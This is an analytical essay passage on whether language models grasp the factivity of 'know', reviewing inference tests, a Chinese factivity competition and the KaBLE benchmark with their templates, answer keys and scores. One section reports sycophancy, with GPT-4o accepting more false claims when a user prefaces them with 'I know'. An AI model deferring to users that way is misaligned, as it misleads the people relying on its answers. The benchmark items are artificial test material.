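In *How relevant to the psychology of mindreading is knowledge-first epistemology?*, Pierre Jacob asks whether factivity is primarily a property of verbs such as "know" or of the states they describe. The answer affects how we interpret all this evidence. Williamson holds that factivity belongs to the states. So do Jonathan Phillips and Aaron Norby, who argued in 2019 that an animal can count as a mindreader if it tracks what others know and keeps this separate from its own view of the world.

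If factivity is a property of mental states, animals without language can respond to it, and experiments with apes can provide evidence about the same thing that "know" describes. Jacob doubts that this evidence is as direct as Phillips and Norby suggest, because many of the experiments test whether an animal recognises ignorance. Suppose a banana is in a box and Sally does not know it. She may wrongly believe that it is elsewhere, she may never have thought about it, or she may have guessed correctly. A false belief is not factive, and having no thought about the banana hardly seems to be a mental state.

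Phillips and Norby compare mindreading with making maps. Anne, who put the banana in the box, can make a map for Sally by copying her own and removing the banana. Jacob objects that neither map shows that Sally doesn't know about the banana. To predict what Sally will do, Anne must also understand that the second map represents how Sally sees things, which takes more than removing the banana from a copy.

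His objection is strong against the claim that tracking ignorance is enough for mindreading. It is weaker against the claim that apes recognise knowledge, because the experiments also included rivals who had seen the food, and one experiment required apes to rely on someone who knew more than they did.

If factivity belongs primarily to verbs, it concerns what sentences containing "know" imply. Apes don't use such sentences, so their behaviour can show that they track who has seen what, but not that they treat anything as factive. The relevant evidence would then come from people who use the words, such as young children who treat "think" as factive. Philosophers could still defend the truth axiom by appealing to what "know" means.

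The answer also matters for language models, which learn these verbs from text. If factivity is a property of the verb, a model that uses "know" correctly in every kind of sentence understands it as well as anyone. But if factivity is a property of the mental state, such a model might still be unable to recognise that another creature is aware of its surroundings, which an ape can do. Researchers have given language models false-belief stories like Sally's, but the order in which children learn is a poor guide to what will be difficult for models. Young children say "know" far more often than "think", whereas the two words occur in a ratio of 53 to 47 in one large collection of American English that Nagel cites.

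## Inference tests with factive and non-factive verbs

The most direct way to test whether a language model understands "know" is to give it a sentence containing the verb and ask what follows from it. Computer scientists already had a format for such questions, natural language inference, in which a program reads two short texts and decides how the second relates to the first. The format needs no story, so a wrong answer is easier to trace to the verb than in a false-belief task like Sally's.

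### Premise, hypothesis and label

The first text is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. Ziembicki, Wróblewska and Seweryn (2022), in *Polish Natural Language Inference and Factivity*, define the three possible answers, or labels, as follows:

- Entailment: if the premise is true, the hypothesis must be true.
- Contradiction: if the premise is true, the hypothesis must be false.
- Neutral: if the premise is true, the hypothesis may be true or false.

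| Premise | Hypothesis: "The museum is closed" | Hypothesis: "The museum is not closed" |
|---|---|---|
| Mara knows that the museum is closed. | Entailment | Contradiction |
| Mara thinks that the museum is closed. | Neutral | Neutral |

The labels for "knows" follow from the truth axiom. The sentence with "thinks" describes only Mara's opinion, which may be wrong, so it settles neither hypothesis. If Mara is sensible, the museum is probably closed, but the labels concern only what must be true.

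### Scoring the contrast

Suppose a test contains 100 items with "knows" and 100 with "thinks", and every item tests whether the complement itself follows. The correct label is "entailment" for every "knows" item and "neutral" for every "thinks" item. The table gives the scores of four invented models. The model that relies on plausibility answers "entailment" when the complement sounds likely, which half of the complements do, and "neutral" otherwise. The model that distinguishes the verbs mislabels one item in ten.

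| Invented model | "Knows" items correct | "Thinks" items correct | Overall, 100 of each | Overall, 180 "knows" and 20 "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "entailment" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Always answers "neutral" | 0% | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| Goes by plausibility | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Distinguishes the verbs | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A model that always answers "entailment" gets full marks on "knows" without taking any notice of the verb. In a test with nine times as many "knows" items as "thinks" items, its overall score is as good as that of the model that distinguishes them. A better measure compares how often a model answers "entailment" for each verb:

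contrast = Pr("entailment" | knows) − Pr("entailment" | thinks)

The contrast is zero for every model in the table except the last, which scores 90 − 10 = 80 percentage points. The contrast is most informative when both sets of items have the same subjects and complements, because then only the verb can explain the difference.

### Adding denials and questions

A model could score 100 points on this contrast and still treat "knows" as if it meant "is right". The two differ when negated, because "Mara doesn't know that the museum is closed" normally suggests that it is closed, whereas "Mara isn't right that the museum is closed" suggests that it is open.

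Test writers disagree about whether denying that someone knows the museum is closed entails that it is closed. Ziembicki and colleagues label such denials as entailment, except under what they call external negation, as in "It is not the case that he managed to open the door", which on their view no longer implies that he tried to. A stricter test writer would label the ordinary denial neutral too, because it only suggests that the museum is closed. Questions fit the format even less well, because a question is neither true nor false and so cannot entail anything.

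It is therefore better to ask about denials and questions separately, in different words. For example, the model could be asked whether the speaker of "Does Mara know that the museum is closed?" seems to take it for granted that the museum is closed. A model that answers yes for "know" but no for both "think" and "is right" has learned the presupposition as well as the entailment.

A system could still pass all these items with the crude rule of answering "entailment", or "yes", whenever a sentence contains "know". The rule would fail on sentences like "Mara knows whether the museum is closed" and "Mara thinks she knows that the museum is closed", which can both be true whether or not the museum is closed.

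### Early tests

Several early tests of this kind used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) summarises two of them. Ross and Pavlick (2019) used 1,500 sentence pairs with 137 verbs and found that people and BERT both tended to treat verbs as veridical, meaning that they accepted the complement as true. Jiang and de Marneffe (2019) tested models on the CommitmentBank, a collection of passages in which verbs occur under negation, in questions, in conditionals and with words such as "might". People had rated how committed each passage's writer seemed to be to the truth of the complement.

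These tests measured whether models agreed with people, not whether the models drew the correct inference. According to Ziembicki and colleagues, Ross and Pavlick collected ratings on a scale from people without special training. If such people tend to take what someone "thinks" as true, a model that imitates them well will too.

Ziembicki and colleagues had linguists label 2,432 Polish examples, which came from real texts and covered 309 verbs. BERT-type models trained on these examples reached an F1 score of about 89%. F1 is high only if a model finds most of the items with a given label and seldom gives that label to others. Adding grammatical information that experts had prepared by hand raised the score to about 91%. The hardest examples were those in which a non-factive verb came with an entailment. For instance, "She was not told that he was already married" can convey that he was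 married if the speaker stresses the right words. A model that has only learned a list of factive verbs will get such sentences wrong.

### Basmov and colleagues

Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, tested models that could answer in words without being trained for the task. They started with pairs of sentences where almost anyone can tell whether the first entails the second, such as "A balloon hit a light post" and "Something hit a light post". They then placed each premise inside a longer sentence. "She realized that a balloon hit a light post" still entails that something hit a light post, but "I suspect a balloon hit a light post" does not.

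The researchers used 23 presupposition triggers, 21 of them factive expressions such as "know", "realize" and "be glad", and 23 non-factive expressions such as "feel", "hope" and "believe". They combined each expression with 100 premises, which gave 2,300 pairs of each kind, but they tested some models, including GPT-4, on only 100 of them. The table shows how often each model and a group of people answered "entailment" for pairs like the one about the balloon.

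| | Premise alone | Inside a presupposition trigger | Inside a non-factive expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| People | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 39.0% | 65.4% | 51.0% |
| ChatGPT | 53.0% | 72.3% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| LLaMA 2 | 31.0% | 32.0% | 29.7% |

GPT-4 got every item right in the first two columns, but it behaved almost exactly like the invented model that always answers "entailment". Its contrast was only 3 points, compared with about 16 for ChatGPT, which was much less accurate. Basmov and colleagues grouped the items by their correct label so that an average would not hide such a pattern.

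GPT-4 did better with another kind of pair, such as "She planted blue and purple pansies" and "She planted pansies". It answered "entailment" for 71% of these pairs with triggers and 44% with non-factive expressions, a difference of 27 points. Its difficulty with non-factive expressions therefore depended on which inference it had to avoid drawing. An unclear task can't explain this difficulty, since people chose "neutral" for at least 99% of the items with non-factive expressions.

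Asking ChatGPT to reason step by step did not help it distinguish factive from non-factive expressions. It answered "entailment" less often for both, so it did better on the non-factive items and worse on the factive ones. Basmov and colleagues read a sample of its explanations and found that in 23.6% of cases a wrong explanation came before a correct answer.

Basmov and colleagues' results are limited evidence about "know", because they report no separate figure for that verb and did not negate the non-factive expressions. The models they tested are also from 2023 and much weaker than current ones, so the test design is now more useful than the scores. They wanted to know whether models had learned these inferences from ordinary text, so they gave them no worked examples. The items followed such a regular pattern that a model could have copied it from the examples.

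### The Chinese evaluation of 2025

The largest test devoted to factivity took the opposite approach and let competitors help their models as much as they liked. Cong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of CCL25-Eval Task 4*, describe this competition, the Factivity Inference Evaluation, in which 74 teams submitted results. Its items use three classes of Chinese verbs:

| Class | Example | What "Xiaozhou ___ that Xiaobo came" implies | Answer |
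|---|---|---|---|
| Factive | *zhidao*, "know" | Xiaobo came | True |
| Counter-factive | *huangcheng*, "falsely claim" | Xiaobo did not come | False |
| Non-factive | *xiangxin*, "believe" | Neither | Uncertain |

The answers correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutral. The counter-factive verbs make the test harder to pass with a crude rule, since a model cannot just separate sentences that imply whether a claim is true or false from those that leave it open. Cong and colleagues also included negated sentences. They count "They didn't realize that the situation was already irreversible" as implying that it was irreversible, as Ziembicki and colleagues would.

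The organisers wrote 845 sentences themselves, with as little context as possible, and took another 2,143 from a large collection of Chinese texts at Peking University. Three doctoral students in linguistics labelled the items independently, then discussed their disagreements and settled them by majority vote. The teams received 1,000 of the items as samples a month before the test, which used the remaining 1,988.

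Cong and colleagues say they kept half the predicates (the verbs and similar expressions being tested) out of the sample to see whether the teams' methods would work on new ones, but this seems inconsistent with their counts. The sample contained 70 predicates, the test 78, and the two together 82, so only 12 in the test can have been new.

In one track, teams could change only the instructions they gave a model. In the other, they could also fine-tune it (train it further on examples). The organisers used Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, as the baseline in both.

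| Entry | Constructed sentences | Natural sentences | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without fine-tuning | 53.74% | 69.86% | 65.02% |
| Winner without fine-tuning | 97.80% | 92.58% | 94.01% |
| Baseline with fine-tuning | 94.66% | 88.93% | 90.65% |
| Winner with fine-tuning | 97.80% | 92.52% | 93.96% |

Fine-tuning raised the baseline by more than 25 points but made no difference among the top-scoring teams. Teams could submit two sets of answers a day for a week and see their ranking after each submission, so small differences between the leading scores mean little.

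### How the winning models reached 94%

*System Report for CCL25-Eval Task 4* (Li, Zhong and Chai, 2025) describes a system that won the track without fine-tuning. The team showed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro all 1,000 sample items with their answers, had it work out general rules for each type of predicate, and put these rules into the instructions for the test. The score therefore shows how well Gemini could apply rules derived from solved examples, rather than how it would have interpreted the verbs without help, which is what Basmov and colleagues wanted to measure.

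Many other teams gave similar help. Seventeen reported mentioning the classes of the predicates in their instructions, and the organisers had supplied these classes along with the constructed sample sentences. A simple sentence with *zhidao* hardly tests a model's understanding of the verb if the model has already been told that *zhidao* is factive and that the complements of factive verbs are true.

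Yan, Fan and Zhong (2025), also in a *System Report for CCL25-Eval Task 4*, won the other track. They had models find the main predicate, decide its class, and look for negation and words such as "might" before answering. These steps raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 67.66% to 81.84% before any fine-tuning. GPT-4o scored 93.28% with the same steps. When they fine-tuned the DeepSeek model, they also tried adding test sentences to its training data, labelled with the model's own answers. This could have given the model an unfair advantage, but it raised the score by only a tenth of a point.

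Guidance helped most with the constructed sentences. In *System Report for CCL25-Eval Task 4*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tried different instructions with DeepSeek-R1 on the sample items. With simple instructions, it got 70.67% of the constructed sentences and 79.43% of the natural ones right. With instructions to reason in steps and some solved examples, it got 94.67% and 86%. Its accuracy on constructed sentences thus went from below its accuracy on natural ones to above it, as the baseline's did when the organisers fine-tuned it.

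A likely explanation is that natural sentences contain other clues about whether something happened, while in a constructed sentence the verb is almost the only clue. A model that has not learned the verb classes well would then do worse on the constructed sentences, and one that has just learned the rules would do well on them. However, the DeepSeek model that Yan and colleagues tested did better on the constructed sentences even with simple instructions, so the pattern is not universal.

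Liu and colleagues also compared models with and without extended reasoning before the answer. Reasoning raised the scores of three Chinese model families by between 4.5 and 7.1 points. Unlike the solved examples, it gave the models no new information about the verbs, so the gain suggests that they had learned more about the verbs from ordinary text than their immediate answers showed.

### Verbs that still cause errors

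Cong and colleagues do not break down the errors by verb, so the competition results do not show how often models got *zhidao* wrong. The teams' reports give some indication of what was difficult. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), whose system scored 92.40%, write in *CCL25-Eval任务四系统报告* that language models are weak on verbs whose factivity changes with the context and on verbs with several meanings.

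Chinese linguists have written separate studies of how the factivity of *jide* ("remember") and *wangji* ("forget") varies, and even the factivity of *zhidao* ("know") depends on the grammatical setting. Similarly, in English, "Mara forgot that she had locked the door" implies that she locked it, but "Mara forgot to lock the door" implies that she didn't.

The organisers excluded 38 items with two verbs for "pretend" from the scoring because linguists disagree about the answers. Someone who pretends to be ill is not ill, but it is less clear whether someone who pretends to cough has coughed, since they may produce an audible cough to deceive.

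Some of the remaining errors may also come from sentences that are hard to judge. Liu and colleagues had four models answer the same sample items. When all four agreed, their answer was correct for 97.79% of the constructed sentences and 92.17% of the natural ones. Accuracy fell when only three agreed. They treat such disagreement as a sign that an item is difficult or ambiguous. They also found that pointing out the key predicate to the model lowered its score slightly, from 90.4% to 89%. They suspect that the hint made the model focus too much on the verb and too little on the rest of the sentence.

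The competition is weakest as a test of projection. Liu and colleagues found that negation rarely changed the answer in the natural sentences, so they left the negation step out of their instructions. A high score on those sentences is therefore weak evidence that a model handles negation well.

### Shortcuts in factuality tests

Two members of the same team later argued that high scores in this field often hide poor reasoning. In *From Factuality to Meta-Factivity*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined tests of event factuality, in which a model reads a text and decides whether an event in it happened, with factive verbs among the clues. In the five collections they compared, between 58.1% and 93.7% of the events were labelled as having happened.

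The highest figure comes from MAVEN-FACT, an English collection, where a program that always answered "happened" would label 93.7% of events correctly. GPT-4's F1 score was 94.4 for the most common label and zero for the rarest. The rarest label made up only 0.3% of the items, so the zero is based on few examples, but an overall average would have hidden it.

Liu and colleagues also describe a subtler shortcut. In ModaFact, an Italian collection, models recognise events that the text denies much better than events that it leaves open, although the two are about equally rare. Words such as "not" and "never" mark the denied events, whereas a model has to understand the whole passage to see that it leaves an event open. Sentences with "think" and "believe" usually leave their complements open, so this weakness affects the items that a test of factivity needs.

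They also ran a small experiment in which DeepSeek-V3.2 judged one claim ten times in each of four settings. The claim was that developing the West takes capital and technology, and they count it as factual in every case.

| Sentence | Answers in ten runs |
|---|---|
| "Everyone knows that", followed by the claim | 9 uncertain, 1 factual |
| "People do not know that", followed by the claim | 10 uncertain |
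| The "everyone knows" sentence, then "but" and an official's remark that knowledge and talent are needed more | 10 factual |
| The "people do not know" sentence, then "because" and the same remark | 6 uncertain, 4 factual |

The model's answers are unstable, since an official's opinion about what else is needed should not turn "uncertain" into "factual". But the experiment is less clear evidence that the model misunderstands "know". People readily use "everyone knows" for common opinion, as Hazlett's examples show, and the denial only suggests that the claim is true, so "uncertain" is a defensible answer to both of the shorter sentences. The same experiment with "Mara knows" would have given clearer evidence.

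Liu and colleagues propose a "Meta-Factivity Framework" for designing better tests. It has three levels:

- Recognition: whether the model gives an event the right label.
- Reasoning: whether it gives the same answer each time, for reasons that really support it, and keeps to it when irrelevant details change.
- Regulation: whether it expresses suitable confidence in what it says, notices its own contradictions and corrects them.

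Nobody has yet built the full set of tests the framework calls for. Tests at the reasoning level would improve on most existing ones, because a model that relies on a shortcut is likely to change its answer when the shortcut no longer works. Regulation concerns how a model manages its own claims, which goes well beyond understanding a verb.

One test example shows how hard it is to write the answer key. The model is expected to label the side effect in "The doctor did not deny that the medicine caused the side effect" as factual, and to keep that label when a user adds that the patient reports no side effects. But a doctor may fail to deny a false claim, perhaps because nobody asked, so a model that changed its answer might be reasoning well.

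### Factive verbs in ordinary questions

Choosing a label is an artificial task, and a model that does it well might still ignore the same distinction in conversation. Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, asked models questions in German that took something false for granted. They asked, for example, whether the far-right party AfD resented that its co-leader Tino Chrupalla had held a language course at a conference of the rival CDU. A good answer points out that he didn't hold one.

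The questions used several kinds of presupposition trigger, including factive verbs such as "regret" and "resent". GPT-4o rejected the false claim in 82.43% of its answers to questions with factive verbs and accepted it in 13.79%, more often than with any other kind of trigger. Llama 3, a much smaller model from Meta, rejected it in 18.70% and accepted it in 50.46%. The remaining answers were too vague to classify.

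Accepting the claim is consistent with understanding the verb. A listener who understands "resent" but knows nothing about German politics would also conclude that Chrupalla held the course. To reject the claim, a model has to identify the question's presupposition, recognize that it is false and contradict the user. Recognizing that it is false seems to have mattered a great deal. Across all the triggers, GPT-4o accepted 18.13% of the claims about likely events, such as speeches, but only 1.87% of those about unlikely ones, such as karaoke.

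Jhang tested newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, using a contrast closer to the one between "know" and "think". The models estimated the probability of a statement before and after reading new evidence, which Jhang introduced with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". For example, if the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, it has probably rained, but a water-splashing festival nearby makes this less certain.

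In 13 of 15 set-ups, the models changed their estimates less when told that someone had said something than when told that they had learned it. The difference was between 2.0 and 8.9 percentage points. In these set-ups, the models treated a report as weaker evidence than something learned, although nobody had asked them about the words. The data include no human estimates, so nobody knows how large the difference should be. The sentences also differ in more than the verb, because one says that the model has learned something and the other mentions an unnamed speaker.

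### What a correct answer shows

If a model without special instructions shows a large contrast between "knows" and "thinks", answers correctly about denials and questions, and is not misled by "knows whether" or "thinks she knows", it is hard to deny that the model has learned this part of the verb's meaning. It may only have memorised which verbs imply what, but people who understand "know" also rely on something they have learned about the word. On Williamson's account, having the concept of knowing largely means being disposed to draw the right inferences.

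Factivity is only part of the meaning of "know", however. These tests check whether a sentence containing the verb entails its complement, so they do not show whether a model can distinguish knowledge from a lucky guess. A test in the reverse direction could use the premise "It is raining, and Mara thinks that it is raining" and the hypothesis "Mara knows that it is raining". The correct label is neutral, because she may have guessed. A model that answered "entailment" would be treating "know" as "believe truly", and it could still get full marks on every item in which "know" is in the premise.

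The tests also work best when the model has no prior information about whether the complement is true. Nobody can look up whether Mara's museum is closed, so the model has only the sentence to go on. If the model has learned that the complement is false, that information conflicts with what the verb implies. KaBLE creates this conflict on purpose by using false claims as well as true ones.

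## The KaBLE benchmark and its questions about knowledge

KaBLE, the Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation, is a set of 13,000 questions about what people know, what they believe and what is true. In *Belief in the Machine* (October 2024), Suzgun, Gur and colleagues used it to test 15 language models and concluded that such models lack a robust understanding of the factive nature of knowledge. This is surprising because the best systems in the Chinese competition labelled about 94% of the items correctly, although they had 1,000 solved examples to learn from. KaBLE also asks different questions from the competition, and Suzgun's team scored the answers differently, both of which affect how much the results show about factivity.

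### How the questions are made

Suzgun and colleagues started with 500 true sentences from ten subjects and made a false variant of each. One of their examples of a false claim is that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis. They then put all 1,000 sentences into 13 question templates. A model answers each question by choosing "yes", "no" or "undeterminable".

In the table, p stands for the sentence. The two templates in which only James holds the belief also appear with James and Mary swapped, which brings the total to 13.

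| Question | Accepted answer if p is true | Accepted answer if p is false |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true that p? | Yes | No or undeterminable |
| p. Is it true that p? | Yes | None set |
| I know that p. Is it true that p? | Yes | None set |
| I believe that p. Is it true that p? | Yes | No or undeterminable |
| I believe that p. Do I believe that p? | Yes | Yes |
| I believe that p. Do I really believe that p? | Yes or undeterminable | Yes or undeterminable |
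| James believes that p. Does James believe that p? | Yes | Yes |
| James believes that p, but Mary does not. Does James believe it? | Yes | Yes |
| James knows that Mary knows that p. Is it true that p? | Yes | None set |
| James knows that Mary knows that p. Does Mary know that p? | Yes | None set |
| James knows that Mary knows that p. Does James know that p? | Yes or undeterminable | None set |

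Five templates have no accepted answer when p is false, so 2,500 of KaBLE's 13,000 questions have no answer key. These include all 2,000 questions that ascribe knowledge of something false to the user, James or Mary. The benchmark can therefore measure accuracy on "know" only when p is true.

A model taking an inference test has to decide what follows from a sentence. In five of KaBLE's 13 templates, the question is instead whether p is true, which a model can answer from what it learned in training. The two kinds of question can have different correct answers when the sentence is "I believe that p". People can believe falsehoods, so an inference test would count "neutral" as correct whether or not p is true. KaBLE accepts only "yes" when p is true, so a model that answered "undeterminable" for that reason would be marked wrong.

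A model could ignore everything before the final question and just check p against its stored information. If that information is accurate, the model would correctly answer every scored question that ends in "Is it true that p?", whether the earlier text uses "know", "believe" or neither. KaBLE has no pair of scored questions that differ only in using "know" or "believe" and need different answers. That contrast was the best measure of factivity in the inference tests, and in KaBLE it appears only among the unscored answers.

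### Two versions, and models since superseded

*Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version of the study on 3 November 2025. It covers 24 models, including DeepSeek's R1, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nature Asia's press release, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), gives separate averages for models released before GPT-4o (May 2024) and for GPT-4o and later models.

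| Models | Correct on true sentences | Correct on false sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Before GPT-4o | 84.8% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o and later | 91.1% | 91.5% |

If the journal version kept the preprint's answer key, the older models accepted about 28.5% of the false sentences and the newer ones about 8.5%. Most of the improvement was in accepting fewer false sentences. Both groups did much worse at acknowledging that a user holds a false belief.

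The detailed figures for "know" come from the preprint and describe models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which their makers have since replaced several times. Researchers still use KaBLE. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, ran two of its belief templates on ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), including Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. They varied the verb across 18 expressions, from "believe" to "seriously doubt", but did not include "know". There seems to be no published run of the knowledge questions on a model from 2026, so the preprint's figures show how models behaved in 2024, though they are still useful for judging the questions themselves.

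Scores from the two studies are also hard to compare because the answer keys differ. When a user states a false belief ("I believe that p") and the model is asked whether p is true, Nguyen and Salim count only "no" as correct. Suzgun and colleagues also accept "undeterminable", so a cautious model would score higher under their key.

### When someone claims to know a falsehood

Suppose a user writes "I know that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis" and asks whether it is true. A model that has learned otherwise is faced with three statements that cannot all be correct:

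1. The user knows that p.
2. If the user knows that p, then p.
3. It is false that p.

The second statement is the truth axiom. A model can hold on to it and still defend any of the three answers:

- "Yes" is right if the model accepts that the user knows that p. It then infers p, as it would from the premise of an inference test.
- "No" is right if the model relies on its own information. Since p is false, the user does not know it, whatever the user says. This inference also uses the truth axiom, because Kp → p is equivalent to ¬p → ¬Kp, where ¬ means "not".
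- "Undeterminable" is right if the model sees the conflict and has no good reason to prefer the user's information or its own.

The best answer depends on how one reads the words "I know". In an inference test they would be a premise that the model has to accept, but in a conversation they are a claim by the user, who may be wrong, as the biologist in Buckwalter's experiment was about her crab. KaBLE's template does not make clear which reading is intended. A model might also take "know" in the looser sense that Hazlett describes, in which it means little more than "am convinced".

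The decision not to set an answer was therefore reasonable, but it leaves the benchmark's most direct question about factivity unscored. The answers alone are also weak evidence of whether a model understands "know". A model would show that it misunderstands the verb if it held both that the user knows that p and that p is false. It would then answer "no", but so would a model that understood the verb and concluded that the user does not know that p.

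One more question would tell these two models apart. KaBLE has a template that asks "Do I believe that p?" after "I believe that p", but none that asks "Do I know that p?" after "I know that p". Given a model's answers to both "Is it true that p?" and "Do I know that p?", three of the nine possible pairs conflict with the truth axiom:

- p is false, but the user knows it.
- p is false, but it is undeterminable whether the user knows it.
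- It is undeterminable whether p is true, but the user knows it.

The other six pairs are consistent. A test scored this way would check only whether a model's two answers are consistent with each other, so it would not need an answer key for p. Its designers also would not have to decide beforehand how far a model should trust its users.

### GPT-4o's answers to false sentences

False sentences after "I know" have no answer key, but readers can still calculate how often GPT-4o answered "yes" to them from the preprint's results. They can do the same for questions that begin with "I believe" and for questions with no preface.

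| What comes before the question | "Yes" on false sentences | Out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| "I know that p" | About 22% | About 110 |
| No preface | About 9% | About 45 |
| "I believe that p" | About 7% | About 35 |

The words "I know" more than doubled the share of falsehoods that GPT-4o accepted, from 9% to 22%. With 500 sentences in each row, chance alone would seldom produce a difference of more than four or five percentage points, so this rise is real. The fall from 9% to 7% after "I believe" could easily be due to chance.

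The contrast between "know" and "believe" is thus 22 − 7 = 15 percentage points, and nearly all of it comes from "know". In an inference test, 15 points would be a poor result, because a model that understood both verbs would score close to 100. This test has no such target. GPT-4o would have answered "yes" to all 500 sentences if it had understood "know" and always believed its users. If it had understood "know" but always relied on its own information, the preface would have changed nothing and the figure would have stayed at 9%. A model with a perfect grasp of factivity could therefore answer "yes" to anywhere between 9% and 100% of the sentences.

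Suzgun and colleagues note the same effect on accuracy, with models averaging 92.1% on questions with explicit cues such as "I know" and 85.7% on questions without them. KaBLE has an accepted answer after "I know" only when p is true, so the higher figure must come from true sentences, where "yes" is always right. A model that says "yes" more readily will do better on those without checking anything more carefully, but it will also accept more falsehoods, as GPT-4o did. The exact comparison is also unclear, because they report the same two percentages elsewhere as the accuracy for confirming true beliefs and for true sentences in general.

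### Factivity, trust or a verbal cue

At least three explanations could account for why "I know" made GPT-4o say "yes" more often. The model may have drawn on the factivity of the verb. It may have treated the user as a confident and therefore probably reliable source. Or it may have reacted to the word "know" because true statements tend to follow it in the model's training text. Suzgun and colleagues prefer the last explanation and suggest that models rely too much on surface patterns in language.

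Research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, makes trust in the speaker a serious candidate explanation. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites findings that models become more sycophantic as users express more commitment, from asking a question to making a statement to expressing a conviction. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites similar results, including a finding that sycophancy is stronger when users state a claim in the first person. "I know that p" expresses conviction in the first person, so these results suggest it should make a model more agreeable even if "know" were not factive.

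It is less certain whether this counts as trust. Someone who trusts a source sensibly considers how much the source is likely to know. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports conflicting evidence on whether models do this. Anagnostidis and Bulian found in 2024 that models give way more readily to authoritative and confident sources, whereas Wang and co-authors found in 2025 that a user's opinion could override what a model had learned regardless of the expertise the user claimed. If expertise makes no difference, the model is deferring to the user rather than weighing the user's word as evidence.

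A model that trusts the user should accept p slightly more often after "I believe that p" than with no preface, because the user is vouching for p, if weakly. GPT-4o accepted it no more often, and perhaps less. This may not count against trust, however, because "believe" may itself suggest doubt. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) discusses the linguist Emmanuel Chemla's proposal that "John thinks A" can weakly imply that A is false, presumably because a speaker who took A for granted would have said "knows". If so, "I believe" gives the model a reason to accept p, because the user vouches for it, and a reason to doubt p, because the user chose the weaker verb. Comparing "know" only with "believe" can then exaggerate the effect of "know", so the figure with no preface is a useful baseline.

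The idea that models rely on a verbal cue is the hardest to assess, because relying on the word "know" is not always a fault. People rely on it too when they conclude from "Mara knows that it is raining" that it is raining. It is a fault when a model relies on the word in sentences that imply nothing about whether p is true, such as "I wish I knew whether p" or "I used to think I knew that p". KaBLE has no such sentences.

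The GPT-4o figures show that the model treated "I know" and "I believe" differently. They cannot show why, since "I know" is both factive and more confident than "I believe". A template with "I am certain that p" would have helped a good deal to separate the two effects, because someone can be as confident as a person who knows and still be wrong. Given the research on sycophancy, trust or deference explains the figures at least as well as factivity does. Trust or deference also fits the fact that the preface changed GPT-4o's answer for only about one false sentence in eight.

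### What James knows that Mary knows

The questions about nested knowledge, in which one person knows what another person knows, are better evidence for the conclusion about factivity. Suzgun and colleagues report that some models do well when asked whether Mary knows that p, but are significantly less accurate when asked whether p is true or whether James knows it.

Anyone who accepts the truth axiom can derive p from "James knows that Mary knows that p" by using the axiom twice. If K<sub>J</sub> stands for "James knows that" and K<sub>M</sub> for "Mary knows that", the first use derives K<sub>M</sub>p from K<sub>J</sub>K<sub>M</sub>p, and the second derives p from K<sub>M</sub>p.

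1. K<sub>J</sub>K<sub>M</sub>p. This is the premise.
2. K<sub>J</sub>K<sub>M</sub>p → K<sub>M</sub>p. This is the truth axiom for James. What he knows is that Mary knows that p, so it is true that she does.
3. K<sub>M</sub>p, from lines 1 and 2.
4. K<sub>M</sub>p → p. This is the truth axiom for Mary.
5. p, from lines 3 and 4.

The derivation works only if both verbs are "know". If James merely believes that Mary knows that p, he may be wrong about her, and line 3 does not follow. If he knows only that Mary believes that p, the derivation establishes her belief but not p, since she may be wrong.

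When asked whether p is true, GPT-4o scored 95.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 35.8%. Only the true sentences have an accepted answer, so these scores mean about 475 and 179 correct answers out of 500.

GPT-4o's score is weak evidence of whether it can carry out the derivation, because it could have ignored James and Mary and recognised the great majority of the sentences as true. Claude's low score is more informative, because here every sensible approach leads to the same answer. The sentence entails p, and a model that ignored the sentence and relied on its own information would usually have said "yes" too. When asked directly whether a true sentence is true, GPT-4o and later models in the journal version were right 91.1% of the time on average. Mentioning James and Mary must have caused Claude to miss an answer it could otherwise have given.

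The model may have treated the sentence as hearsay, on the grounds that what two strangers think cannot settle a question about the world. That would be a correct response to "James believes that Mary believes that p" but a wrong one to the sentence it was given, which used "knows". It could also have responded cautiously because the question was odd and artificial, whatever the verb. Asking the same question with "believes" in place of "knows" would help to decide between these explanations, since a model that was only being cautious about odd questions should be equally cautious with both verbs.

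The question whether Mary knows that p offers another way to check. Suppose a model answers "yes" to it for a share C of the sentences, and says that p is true for a smaller share V. Then for at least

C − V

of the sentences, the model has said that Mary knows that p without accepting p. With Claude's V of 35.8% and an imaginary C of 90%, this would be at least 54.2% of the sentences, and in all of those cases the two answers would conflict with the truth axiom. A large gap of this kind would be much stronger evidence of a failure to grasp factivity than a low score on either question. It would also work for the false sentences, where no key exists, although a model that gives the two answers in separate conversations has no chance to notice that they conflict.

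### Does James know it too?

The last of the nested questions asks whether James himself knows that p. The truth axiom is not enough to answer it. It shows that p is true if James knows that Mary knows it, but p could be true without James having realised it. To get to James's own knowledge, one also has to assume something about how he reasons:

1. James knows that Mary knows that p.
2. James knows that if Mary knows that p, then p.
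3. James puts these two things together and comes to know that p.

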